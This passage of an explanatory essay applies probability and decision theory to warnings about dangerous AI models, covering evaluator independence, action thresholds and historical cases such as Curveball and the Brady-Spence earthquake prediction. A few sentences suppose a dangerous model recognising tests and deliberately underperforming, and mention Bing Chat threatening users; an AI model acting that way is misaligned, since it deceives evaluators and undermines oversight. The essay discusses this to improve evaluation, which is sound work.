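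Osimani and Landes find a different exception in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their version, even a good source makes occasional mistakes, and a biased one, such as a company-sponsored drug study, gives positive reports more often than a good one would but is still influenced by the truth. One source can then be better than two if the biased source separates true claims from false ones better than the good source does. An over-eager team of hackers might be like this if it caught almost every dangerous AI model but raised a few more false alarms. The minister would have little reason to regret learning that a source was biased in this way.

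### Different testers or different tasks?

Evidence can vary in what it tests as well as in its sources, a distinction Claveau and Grenier draw in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. A hypothesis usually makes certain observations more likely without guaranteeing them, and two sources may look for the same observation or for different ones. Claveau and Grenier show that two sources can support the hypothesis less when they look for different observations than when they look for the same one, even if the sources are probably reliable.

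Their numbers can be applied to a hacking test with two very difficult intrusions, each of which a dangerous AI model would manage 33 per cent of the time and a harmless one 1 per cent of the time. The prior probability of danger is 50 per cent. The laboratory is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, and if it is unreliable, there is a 33 per cent chance that it has a fixed bias towards reporting success. When the laboratory reports success at one intrusion, the probability of danger rises to 79 per cent, but when it then reports success at the other, the probability falls to 67 per cent.

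The probability of danger falls because even a dangerous AI model would succeed at both intrusions only about 11 per cent of the time. A more likely explanation is that the laboratory counts failures as successes, and the probability of that rises from 8 per cent at the start to 67 per cent after both reports. If the laboratory had only repeated its first task, the probability of danger would have stayed at 79 per cent. When one team reports successes on several very hard tasks and no failures, the minister should therefore ask how the team scored them.

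A second team does not remove the effect entirely. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the sources are independent, but each has only a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and the result they look for would occur 25 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 66 per cent. A second source raises it to 85 per cent if it finds the same result and to 79 per cent if it finds a different supporting result. After a surprising success on a hard task, it may therefore be more useful for a second team to repeat that task before inventing a new one.

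These reversals are exceptions. When Claveau and Grenier compared identical tests with fully independent ones, a reversal could occur only if the result was better at ruling out a false hypothesis than at detecting a true one. Very hard tasks fit that description, because a success is strong evidence of danger but even a dangerous AI model often fails. Across all the combinations of values they examined, more variety was better about three times as often as it was worse, even in the least favourable version. They conclude that the thesis can serve as an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

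### Sources that are partly independent

So far the sources have been either fully independent or effectively the same, but most real sources are somewhere in between. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported particles called neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. As Claveau explains, the ICARUS team could check the result with its own detector, but both teams used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. ICARUS could therefore reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

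Claveau tried to measure degrees of independence and found a few cases in which slightly more independence gave slightly less support, all with sources that were less than 18 per cent likely to be reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that the measure produces negative probabilities for some values. With a simpler, linear measure, Claveau's exceptions disappear. The same flaw affects Claveau and Grenier's work on degrees of independence, but not the two examples above, which do not use the measure. Landes does not think he has vindicated the thesis, because the exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

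On Landes's measure, two half-independent sources can be treated like a pair with a 50 per cent chance of being fully linked (both are reliable or both have the same bias) and a 50 per cent chance of being fully independent. With the original numbers, they would both warn about 72 per cent of dangerous AI models (halfway between 80 and 64) and 12 per cent of harmless ones (halfway between 20 and 4). The likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability of danger rises to 40 per cent.

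A fully independent second source would thus raise the probability from 31 to 64 per cent, but a half-independent one provides little more than a quarter of that gain. Shared faults reduce the gain this much because they cause most of the false agreement. Even a 10 per cent chance that the sources are bound to be right or wrong together lowers the final probability from 64 to 57 per cent.

Adding more sources does not solve this. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the sources are all right or all wrong together, the probability of danger peaks at about 70 per cent with four unanimous warnings, then falls to about 50 per cent with ten. Ten independent sources that each missed one danger in five would rarely all warn of the same danger, so unanimity suggests that the minister is in effect hearing from one source.

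Madsen and colleagues instead represent partial dependence as a shared background that affects each source's reliability. They give the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but all took the same poor medical course. The doctors may differ in ability and may never have discussed the patient, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed. An intelligence agency faces the same problem if several reports of weapons of mass destruction, like those about Iraq before the 2003 war, turn out to rely on the same flawed approach.

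### Must agreeing experts be independent?

Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement gives a novice more evidence for a claim only if, given that the first expert accepts it, the second is more likely to accept it when it is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever a guru says do not meet this condition, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Likewise, a laboratory that repeats a test with the same fixed bias adds nothing to the first result.

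In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that the principle is not true in general. He says that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

In the source model, a dependent opinion can count as evidence about the source's reliability. Suppose a respected security specialist has not seen the AI model but endorses the laboratory's warning because she knows its testers well and trusts them. She has no independent evidence of the danger, but her endorsement may be evidence that the laboratory is reliable. If it raises the prior probability of reliability, *r*, from 60 to 80 per cent, the warning's likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 9, and the probability of danger becomes 50 per cent instead of 31. To justify that increase in *r*, she would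 have to be about 2.7 times as likely to endorse a reliable laboratory as an unreliable one. If she would endorse anything the laboratory said, her endorsement would add no evidence.

Her endorsement can do this only once. If ten colleagues sign the same letter because she did, the minister learns something about her reputation but little more about the laboratory. In a related process that economists call an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each may reasonably copy the earlier decisions instead of using what they know themselves. Coady uses this research to show what he thinks is right in Goldman's principle. A minister who hears that five governments have accepted a warning should therefore ask which of them reached a view before hearing from the others.

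### What two AI evaluators may share

Claveau and Grenier point out that two research teams with different equipment may still share mistaken background assumptions or a bias in what they publish. Two organisations that evaluate an AI model may have even more in common.

Both evaluators may depend on the developer for access. If the developer gives them the same early version of the AI model, they will both miss an ability that appears only in the finished one. If the developer leaves the safety filters on, both may mistake a refusal to attack a network for an inability to do so. They may also use the same tasks, perhaps because good ones are expensive to write. Both would then record a false success if a task had a loophole or if the model had seen leaked answers in training.

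Shared elicitation methods mostly create the opposite error. Two teams that use the same prompts, tools and limit on attempts may both miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. The effect of shared funding on a particular result is harder to trace. Two evaluators that rely on the same donor, or on future contracts with the same developer, may both hesitate to publish a finding that would displease that donor or developer.

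The developer's briefing is the easiest of these to overlook. Before the tests begin, the developer may tell both teams what the AI model is good at, which dangers seem realistic and what its own testers found. This saves time, which can matter when access lasts only a few days, but it may also lead both teams to look in the same places and interpret ambiguous results in the same way. An evaluator that writes down its plan and first findings before the briefing can at least show afterwards what it found on its own.

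A weakness shared by two evaluators makes their agreement less convincing only if it could have caused what they reported. If both used the same weak prompts and still found that the AI model could break into a hospital network, the prompts cannot explain the warning, though they could easily explain two all-clears. So the minister should ask first what the evaluators reported, and then whether they share anything that would have led them to report it whether or not it was true.

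### Why confident all-clears are the most fragile

An expert's estimate of a risk assumes that the expert's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens when it may not be. One of their concerns was the safety of particle accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The total probability of catastrophe is then:

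P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

The expert's report provides only P(*X* given *A*), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the stated one, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

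A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Simple mistakes can have large effects, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

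According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model applies that theory poorly, or its calculation is wrong. In a hacking evaluation, the theory might be that success on practice networks predicts success on real ones. The model would be the choice of networks and the number of attempts, and the calculation would be the scoring. Even if each is 99 per cent likely to be adequate, the argument has about a 3 per cent chance of failing.

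If a risk estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument behind it could as easily mean that the estimate is too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise, so doubt about the argument can change it noticeably only by raising it. Likewise, doubt should lower an estimate that a catastrophe is virtually certain.

Most capability warnings give less extreme probabilities, so allowing for flawed reasoning changes them little. Suppose a warning leads the minister to put the probability of danger at 31 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the reasoning behind this figure is flawed. If it is flawed, the probability returns to the prior of 10 per cent, so the corrected figure is 30 per cent. Now suppose a laboratory gives an all-clear, putting the probability of a dangerous capability at 1 in 10,000. With the same prior and chance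 of a flaw, the corrected figure is about 1 in 200, or 50 times what the laboratory claimed. Whether that is low enough to release the AI model depends on the downsides of acting, but the minister should not decide as if the figure were 1 in 10,000.

An all-clear can also be weaker evidence than the source model implies, because Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source's reliability does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. That is sensible for a thermometer, but an AI model with dangerous abilities may also be better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Suppose the laboratory is 60 per cent likely to be reliable when the AI model is harmless but only 30 per cent likely when it is dangerous. With the other values unchanged, an all-clear would leave the probability of danger at nearly 5 per cent instead of just under 3.

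A second argument can help a great deal if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments both put a catastrophe at one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But if the arguments share one flaw in ten, the total risk is still about one in 10 million.

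The same is true of the laboratory's all-clear. A second evaluator with a fully independent 5 per cent chance of error would reduce the corrected probability from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,900. But if the likely flaw is weak elicitation and the second evaluator uses the laboratory's own prompts and tools, the probability stays at 1 in 200 no matter how many times they repeat the test.

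## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

Whether a 31 per cent chance of danger is enough to act on depends on the action. A minister might order another test at 5 per cent but want to be much surer of the danger before keeping a useful product off the market. Decision theory makes the threshold exact by comparing the losses a measure would cause with the harm it would prevent.

### The action threshold

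Let *p* be the probability that an AI model is dangerous and *H* the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody intervened. A measure costs *C* and averts a fraction *f* of that harm. On average it averts *p* × *f* × *H*, so it is worth taking when:

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *H*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose the harm is 100 units. Limiting access to a few vetted customers loses 5 units and averts 30 per cent of the harm, so its threshold is 5/30, or about 17 per cent. Withholding release loses 45 units and averts all of the harm, so its threshold is 45 per cent. But compared with limiting access, withholding loses 40 more units and averts the other 70, so the minister should prefer it only above 40/70, or about 57 per cent.

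The table gives the average loss from each choice, counting both the cost of the measure and the harm that remains.

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Limit access | Withhold release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no warning) | 10 | 12 | 45 |
| 31% (one warning) | 31 | 27 | 45 |
| 64% (two independent warnings) | 64 | 50 | 45 |

The minister should therefore do nothing at 10 per cent, limit access at 31 per cent and withhold release at 64 per cent. At 50 per cent, withholding release would be better than doing nothing but worse than limiting access, so an official who compared it only with doing nothing would wrongly withhold release.

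The estimate of harm matters as much as the probability. If the harm were 200 units, the minister should withhold release after a single warning, and if it were 50, the minister should do nothing. The estimate also has to fit the circumstances. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that the same capability can be a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on the available mitigations and current threats. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks will do less damage once hospitals have fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

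AI developers seldom do this calculation openly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. Thresholds are easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the harm when deciding whether to act, but whoever sets the threshold has already made a judgement about that harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving misuse thresholds from expected harm, though it finds that data on biological risks is scarce.

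### What is a further test worth?

After the first warning, the minister could ask for a second test before choosing. Suppose this test has the same rates as the laboratory's (80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms) and its reliability is independent of the laboratory's. It has a 38.5 per cent chance of also giving a warning, in which case the minister would withhold release and lose 45 units. It has a 61.5 per cent chance of giving an all-clear, which would return the probability of danger to 10 per cent. The minister would then do nothing and lose 10 units on average.

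The average loss is 23.46 units with the test and 26.54 units if the minister limits access without it. The test therefore reduces the average loss by about 3.1 units, and the minister should order it only if the fee and the delay together add less than that.

The test is valuable because its result would change the decision. If the laboratory reran its own test with the same fixed bias, the result would be worth nothing. A half-independent test would be worth only about 0.6 units, because a second warning would raise the probability to 40 per cent and the minister would still limit access. Even a perfect test would be worth only 12.7 units.

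An all-clear can also be too weak to change a decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides, meaning that testers send a model many prompts and get no harmful answers. In one example, a model of elevated risk gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is then 0.77 times as likely from the riskier model as from the acceptable one. That result would lower the minister's probability of danger from 31 per cent to about a quarter, which is still above the threshold for limiting access. The minister would need a clean result on about 1,600 prompts to get below the threshold.

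If harmful answers were ten times as common in both kinds of model, 520 clean prompts would be enough, lowering the probability to about 3 per cent. A minister can ask for this calculation before the test begins. It assumes that the prompts are roughly independent trials, and Kaur warns that a clean result would be less informative if the model recognised the test and used a single strategy throughout.

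### Acting while the evidence comes in

Waiting for a test can do harm, but the minister can restrict the model in the meantime. Suppose the test takes a month, and costs and harms build up evenly over a year. Compared with limiting access all year and never testing, and ignoring the fee, testing would save 2.8 units if access were limited during the test, 2.5 if the model were left unrestricted, and 1.3 if it were withheld. The best interim measure here is therefore to limit access, which the evidence already supports.

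A temporary hold is more attractive if the harm would come early. Suppose a dangerous model would do a quarter of its damage in the first month, and a hold would give hospitals time to prevent it. The loss for the month would then be 3.75 units with a hold and 5.8 with limited access, including the harm that limiting access does not prevent.

A company can restore a customer's access in an afternoon, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download. If the only choices were publishing and withholding, publishing would have the lower average loss after one warning. But the independent test would then be worth 7.3 units, because the minister would have no low-loss middle option, and it would be worth holding publication for a month to run the test.

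Economists have studied the same trade-off for climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. It reports that in realistic climate models, irreversible damage usually makes acting early the better choice. For AI, whether to wait may depend on the danger. A few weeks of testing could settle whether a model can break into a replica network, but evidence about whether a future system would escape human control may take much longer to gather than the system takes to develop.

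Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules for AI should come early and be provisional, because mature ones could take decades. He wants critics to worry less about a first version's lack of rigour and more about how often its owners revise it. This suggests that the minister's order should expire on a fixed date and state in advance which test results would be grounds for lifting or tightening it. Without an expiry date, a measure that was worth taking for a month could easily stay in place for years, imposing a much greater burden than the minister had weighed.

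### What false alarms cost

At the laboratory's error rates, a minister who limits access after every warning will restrict 18 harmless models for every 8 dangerous ones. The policy is still worthwhile because the 26 restrictions cause 130 units of harm in total, while the 8 that are needed prevent 240.

However, this calculation leaves out the credibility lost through false alarms. After a few of them, companies may comply less readily and the public may ignore the next warning. If each false alarm did more than about 6 units of damage to credibility, limiting access at 31 per cent would no longer be worthwhile. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes an account of hospital software meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Doctors who learn to ignore false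 alerts may also ignore true ones.

A minister can limit the damage from a false alarm by publishing the probability along with the decision. People will feel misled if the minister says that a model is dangerous and nothing happens. They have less reason to feel misled if the minister gave the chance as one in three, though many will probably still remember only that the government raised an alarm.

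Exaggerating the harm causes false alarms too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what would happen if a regulator dramatically overestimated how likely or severe a catastrophe was, and so delayed AI adoption. If the minister mistook a harm of 100 units for one of 200, the first warning would lead to a ban that wasted about 18 units. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, of rules that trigger audits, that some people will tolerate unnecessary scrutiny more readily than missed dangers. One reason is that the two kinds of error harm different people.

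### Does a bigger danger lower the bar?

The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends this principle against commentators who dismiss the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. The principle follows from the formula for the action threshold. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100 and the costs stayed the same, the minister should limit access when the probability is above about 0.2 per cent and withhold release when it is above about 0.6 per cent.

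Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights.

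Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside a warning of catastrophe needs a much stronger case than the person who raised it. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks a warning of catastrophe should be treated the way emergency rooms treat a possible heart attack. But a minister who withholds a product is also penalising a company, and the company will prefer the criminal courts' standard of proof.

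Price mainly discusses when to take a risk seriously, which demands less than acting on it. An investigation takes few resources, so decision-makers can start one without being very sure of the danger. How sure they must be before imposing a ban depends on both the size of the danger and what would be lost under the ban.

The usual objection is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the harm is large enough, anyone can win the argument by describing a worse disaster. A laboratory that multiplied the claimed harm by a thousand would lower the minister's threshold a thousandfold without any new evidence. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, but replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

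That reply works only if those probabilities are credible. A source that would make the same claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence, but a small prior probability multiplied by an enormous harm could still exceed the threshold. The minister therefore needs some other way to tell a serious danger from a bare possibility.

One way to decide whether an unlikely danger deserves attention is to ask for a mechanism. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how some physicists dismissed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. They said quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance of almost anything, even that the collider will make dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the collider's critics had identified a specific process by which it might produce black holes. Someone could examine that process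 and try to rule it out, but there was no proposed process for making dragons to examine.

Johnson recommends that courts unable to judge the physics look at the people behind a safety argument, their stake in the result and how much room the argument leaves for judgement calls. The argument's history can help too. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's new collider might. CERN's 2003 report said that any black holes would evaporate, and after a leading physicist questioned the evaporation theory in 2004, CERN commissioned a different argument. When an all-clear stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing, a minister should wonder whether the conclusion came first, although this history doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

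Price's argument also works only if the cautious option carries no comparable danger. If restricting AI could lead to catastrophe, for example by leaving a country defenceless against a hostile power's AI systems, the low bar for acting applies to that risk too. The minister would still have to compare the two probabilities.

### Can policy rest on a guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no one has a usable probability for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can justify a probability with similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, or with a reliable theory. Scientists combine both methods for asteroids, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal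 judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent.

They argue that track records cannot show whom to believe either. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. Someone could therefore exaggerate the probability of every rare disaster and still have an excellent record.

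The argument also has a moral premise, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, since coercion has to be justified. Price disagrees, and better forecasts would not settle the disagreement. He starts from the harm of missing a catastrophe, so he puts the burden on those who would dismiss the danger.

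Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that their principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. When a catastrophe is a real possibility but nobody can quantify it, he recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The minister's worst cases are a loss of 100 units from doing nothing, 75 from limiting access and 45 from withholding release, so maximin favours withholding. It would still do so if the probability of the 100-unit loss were only 10 per cent, and the minister would then lose 45 units to avoid an average loss of 10. Maximin is therefore hard to defend when the minister has even a rough probability. It also requires the measure's own worst case to be tolerable.

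Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against a warning about a present capability, because specialists can test that directly. Their argument is about extinction, and they accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones such as performance on particular tests. Their doubts apply mainly to the laboratory's further claims about future models and worldwide consequences.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a different case against restrictions. It argues that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. If withholding release averted only 40 per cent of the harm for this reason, its threshold would be 45/40, or more than 100 per cent, and no warning could justify it. This is a stronger objection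 to a ban than the claim that nobody knows the probability, because it holds even if the danger is certain. Its strength depends on how much defenders could do in those months.

### Demanding evidence and producing it

If regulators wait for strong evidence, they may never get it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence about AI depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose and what researchers find easy to measure. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. The paper also points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

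Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

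In the minister's terms, these rules are justified by the value of the further test they make possible. Suppose a registration rule imposed a burden of half a unit per model and made possible an independent test worth 3.1 units. The rule would be worthwhile even though registration alone prevents no attacks. This holds only if the rules impose little burden and produce information that somebody will act on. Casper and colleagues respond to concerns about the burden by noting that the major developers have already committed to the most burdensome measures, but this is less reassuring for a small company that has not. And a ministry that lacks the staff to read 15 kinds of report will gain nothing by collecting them. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building this capacity now because it takes years.

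Secrecy strengthens the case for making developers produce evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers should have to show that their products are safe, because they should understand the threat. It borrows this reasoning from a dissenting judge in a dispute over nuclear tests, who thought that the party causing a possible irreversible harm would hold most of the information about it. If developers had to prove safety, a laboratory that said its system was safe but kept its tests secret could not benefit from the minister's inability to find fault with them.

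The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise other researchers for demanding a high standard of evidence, but those researchers demand it only for "highly committal policy". Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and in a later essay they treat voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention. Both camps could therefore support the minister's independent test. They are much more likely to disagree about whether to withhold release if the test confirms the warning.

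### When a range of probabilities is enough

The minister does not need a precise probability to choose well. In the original example, limiting access is the best choice if the probability of danger is anywhere between about 17 and 57 per cent. If one adviser puts it at 20 per cent and another at 50, the minister can limit access without deciding who is right. If their estimates are 5 and 12 per cent, the minister can leave the model alone.

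The decision is harder when the advisers' estimates fall on either side of the 17 per cent threshold. If they say 10 and 40 per cent, limiting access would waste 2 units if the lower figure is right, and doing nothing would waste 7 if the higher one is. The minister should therefore limit access unless at least 78 per cent confident that the lower figure is right. The advisers could most usefully look for evidence of whether the true figure is above or below 17 per cent.

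Some measures are worth taking however unlikely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. Helping hospitals to repair their networks, for example, might cost 3 units and save 4 by stopping ordinary criminals, so it would be worth doing even if the AI warning were false. If the repairs also averted a fifth of the harm from a dangerous model, the probability of danger needed to justify withholding release would rise from 57 to 71 per cent. Two independent warnings, which bring the probability to 64 per cent, would then no longer justify withholding the model, only limiting access to it.

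## What happened when leaders faced such warnings before AI?

The minister in these calculations knows roughly how reliable a laboratory is and hears exactly what its testers concluded. Real decision-makers often have neither piece of information. Four well-known episodes show how they have handled claims they could not check: an informer's account of weapons laboratories in Iraq, a failed prediction of an earthquake in Peru, the warnings and reassurances before an earthquake in Italy, and the use of secret DNA software in an American murder case.

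### Curveball and Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Previously they had said only that it could have them. They changed their assessment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described germ factories mounted on vehicles to evade inspectors. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both major official American investigations, one by the Senate Intelligence Committee and the other by the Silberman-Robb presidential commission, which reported in 2005, later traced the claim principally to Curveball.

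American analysts could not question Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany, whose intelligence service interviewed him and passed on what he said. It told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them and that he knew no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke it very well and appeared to have a hangover. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports but never tried to check whether he was truthful, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically sound and fitted what they already believed. It met both tests, so the agencies described him as "credible". They apparently meant that his reports were plausible, but a lay reader would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable. A minister who hears that a warning is credible should ask whether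 the sender means that it is plausible or that its source is reliable.

The agencies said they had multiple sources for the laboratories, but the three other people had provided only one report each, and all three proved problematic. The Pentagon's service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war.

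Much of the other support also depended on Curveball, so a lie from him could have produced it. Several allied intelligence services judged his reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were assessing the same reports. Analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons grew more confident partly because of his claims about biological ones. When American forces found two suspicious trailers in 2003, officials showed him photographs of them, and he recognised parts like those he had described.

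A CIA memo of December 2002 also claimed that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design and that "it works". Aftergood (2006) reported in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg had investigated this claim and concluded that no replication took place. The contractors had apparently only prepared drawings.

The analysts explained away evidence against the claim. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that the vehicles supposedly used, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive them. The CIA also told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the laboratories were well hidden. This reasoning was mistaken, because if finding a laboratory would have made the claim more probable, failing to find one had to make it at least slightly less probable.

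Some CIA officers tried to stop colleagues from relying on Curveball. The head of the division that dealt with the German service said its representative had warned him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and had added that the service would deny this in public. One of his subordinates raised these doubts at a heated meeting on 19 December. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting deferred to her and played down the doubts in his written summary.

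Those involved disagree about what the CIA's leaders heard after that. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell, although he and his staff had spent days removing dubious material from his speech. It also found that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories and concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Curveball had said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. The commission reported that two CIA analysts had lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned his reliability, which the Carnegie Endowment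 (2005) called the most damning part of the report.

It is much less clear that better intelligence would have changed the decision to invade. The biological weapons claim was one of several arguments for the war. According to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, the commission said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The case is better evidence of how a weak warning can come to look strong than of how leaders respond to one.

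### The Brady-Spence prediction

In the late 1970s Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, predicted an enormous earthquake off Peru. He had studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a mine shaft suddenly shatters, and believed that similar patterns of small fractures came before earthquakes. William Spence of the US Geological Survey supported him. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes how the details kept changing. In 1977 Brady expected an earthquake of magnitude 8.4 near Lima in late 1980. A year later he expected one of about 9.2 in late 1981. By April 1981 he predicted a major foreshock on 28 June and a main earthquake above magnitude 9 some time later.

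Brady had never published a full account of his theory, though it was not secret. After a meeting in 1979, Paul Krumpe, a science adviser at the American government's disaster assistance office, told his director that the argument was compelling and that several USGS scientists had admitted they could not understand it. This apparently did not make Krumpe doubt the theory, and he spent the next two years promoting it.

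The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of specialists, held a hearing in Colorado on 26 and 27 January 1981. On the first day, Brady talked about cosmological horizons and equations he compared to Einstein's, until the chairman stopped him because nobody could follow. Some news stories then portrayed him as a brilliant young scientist whose theories the panel could not understand.

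On the second day, the panel pressed Brady for specific equations. He eventually gave a simple one, in which larger earthquakes have longer-lasting warning signs. He had said that the signs before a 1971 earthquake in Sylmar, California, lasted about eight years. The supposed signs in Peru went back only seven years, yet he was predicting a much larger earthquake there. Brady replied that other factors, such as temperature, were involved. The panel had found an apparent contradiction without understanding the whole theory, and a layperson could have followed the exchange. Goldman thinks a novice can get this kind of evidence from watching experts handle objections.

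The prediction had hardly any independent evidence behind it. Spence had concluded from past earthquakes and the structure of the seabed that the area could produce a much larger earthquake. That supported the undisputed claim that Peru was at risk, but not Brady's dates.

Brady's supporters could also point to an apparent success. In June 1979 he had written that an earthquake of about magnitude 7 was developing near the Salton Sea in California. That October a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck about 50 kilometres to the south, and Spence wrote to a senior USGS official that this lent credibility to the Peru prediction. But a magnitude 6.4 earthquake releases only about an eighth of the energy of a magnitude 7, and earthquakes are frequent in southern California.

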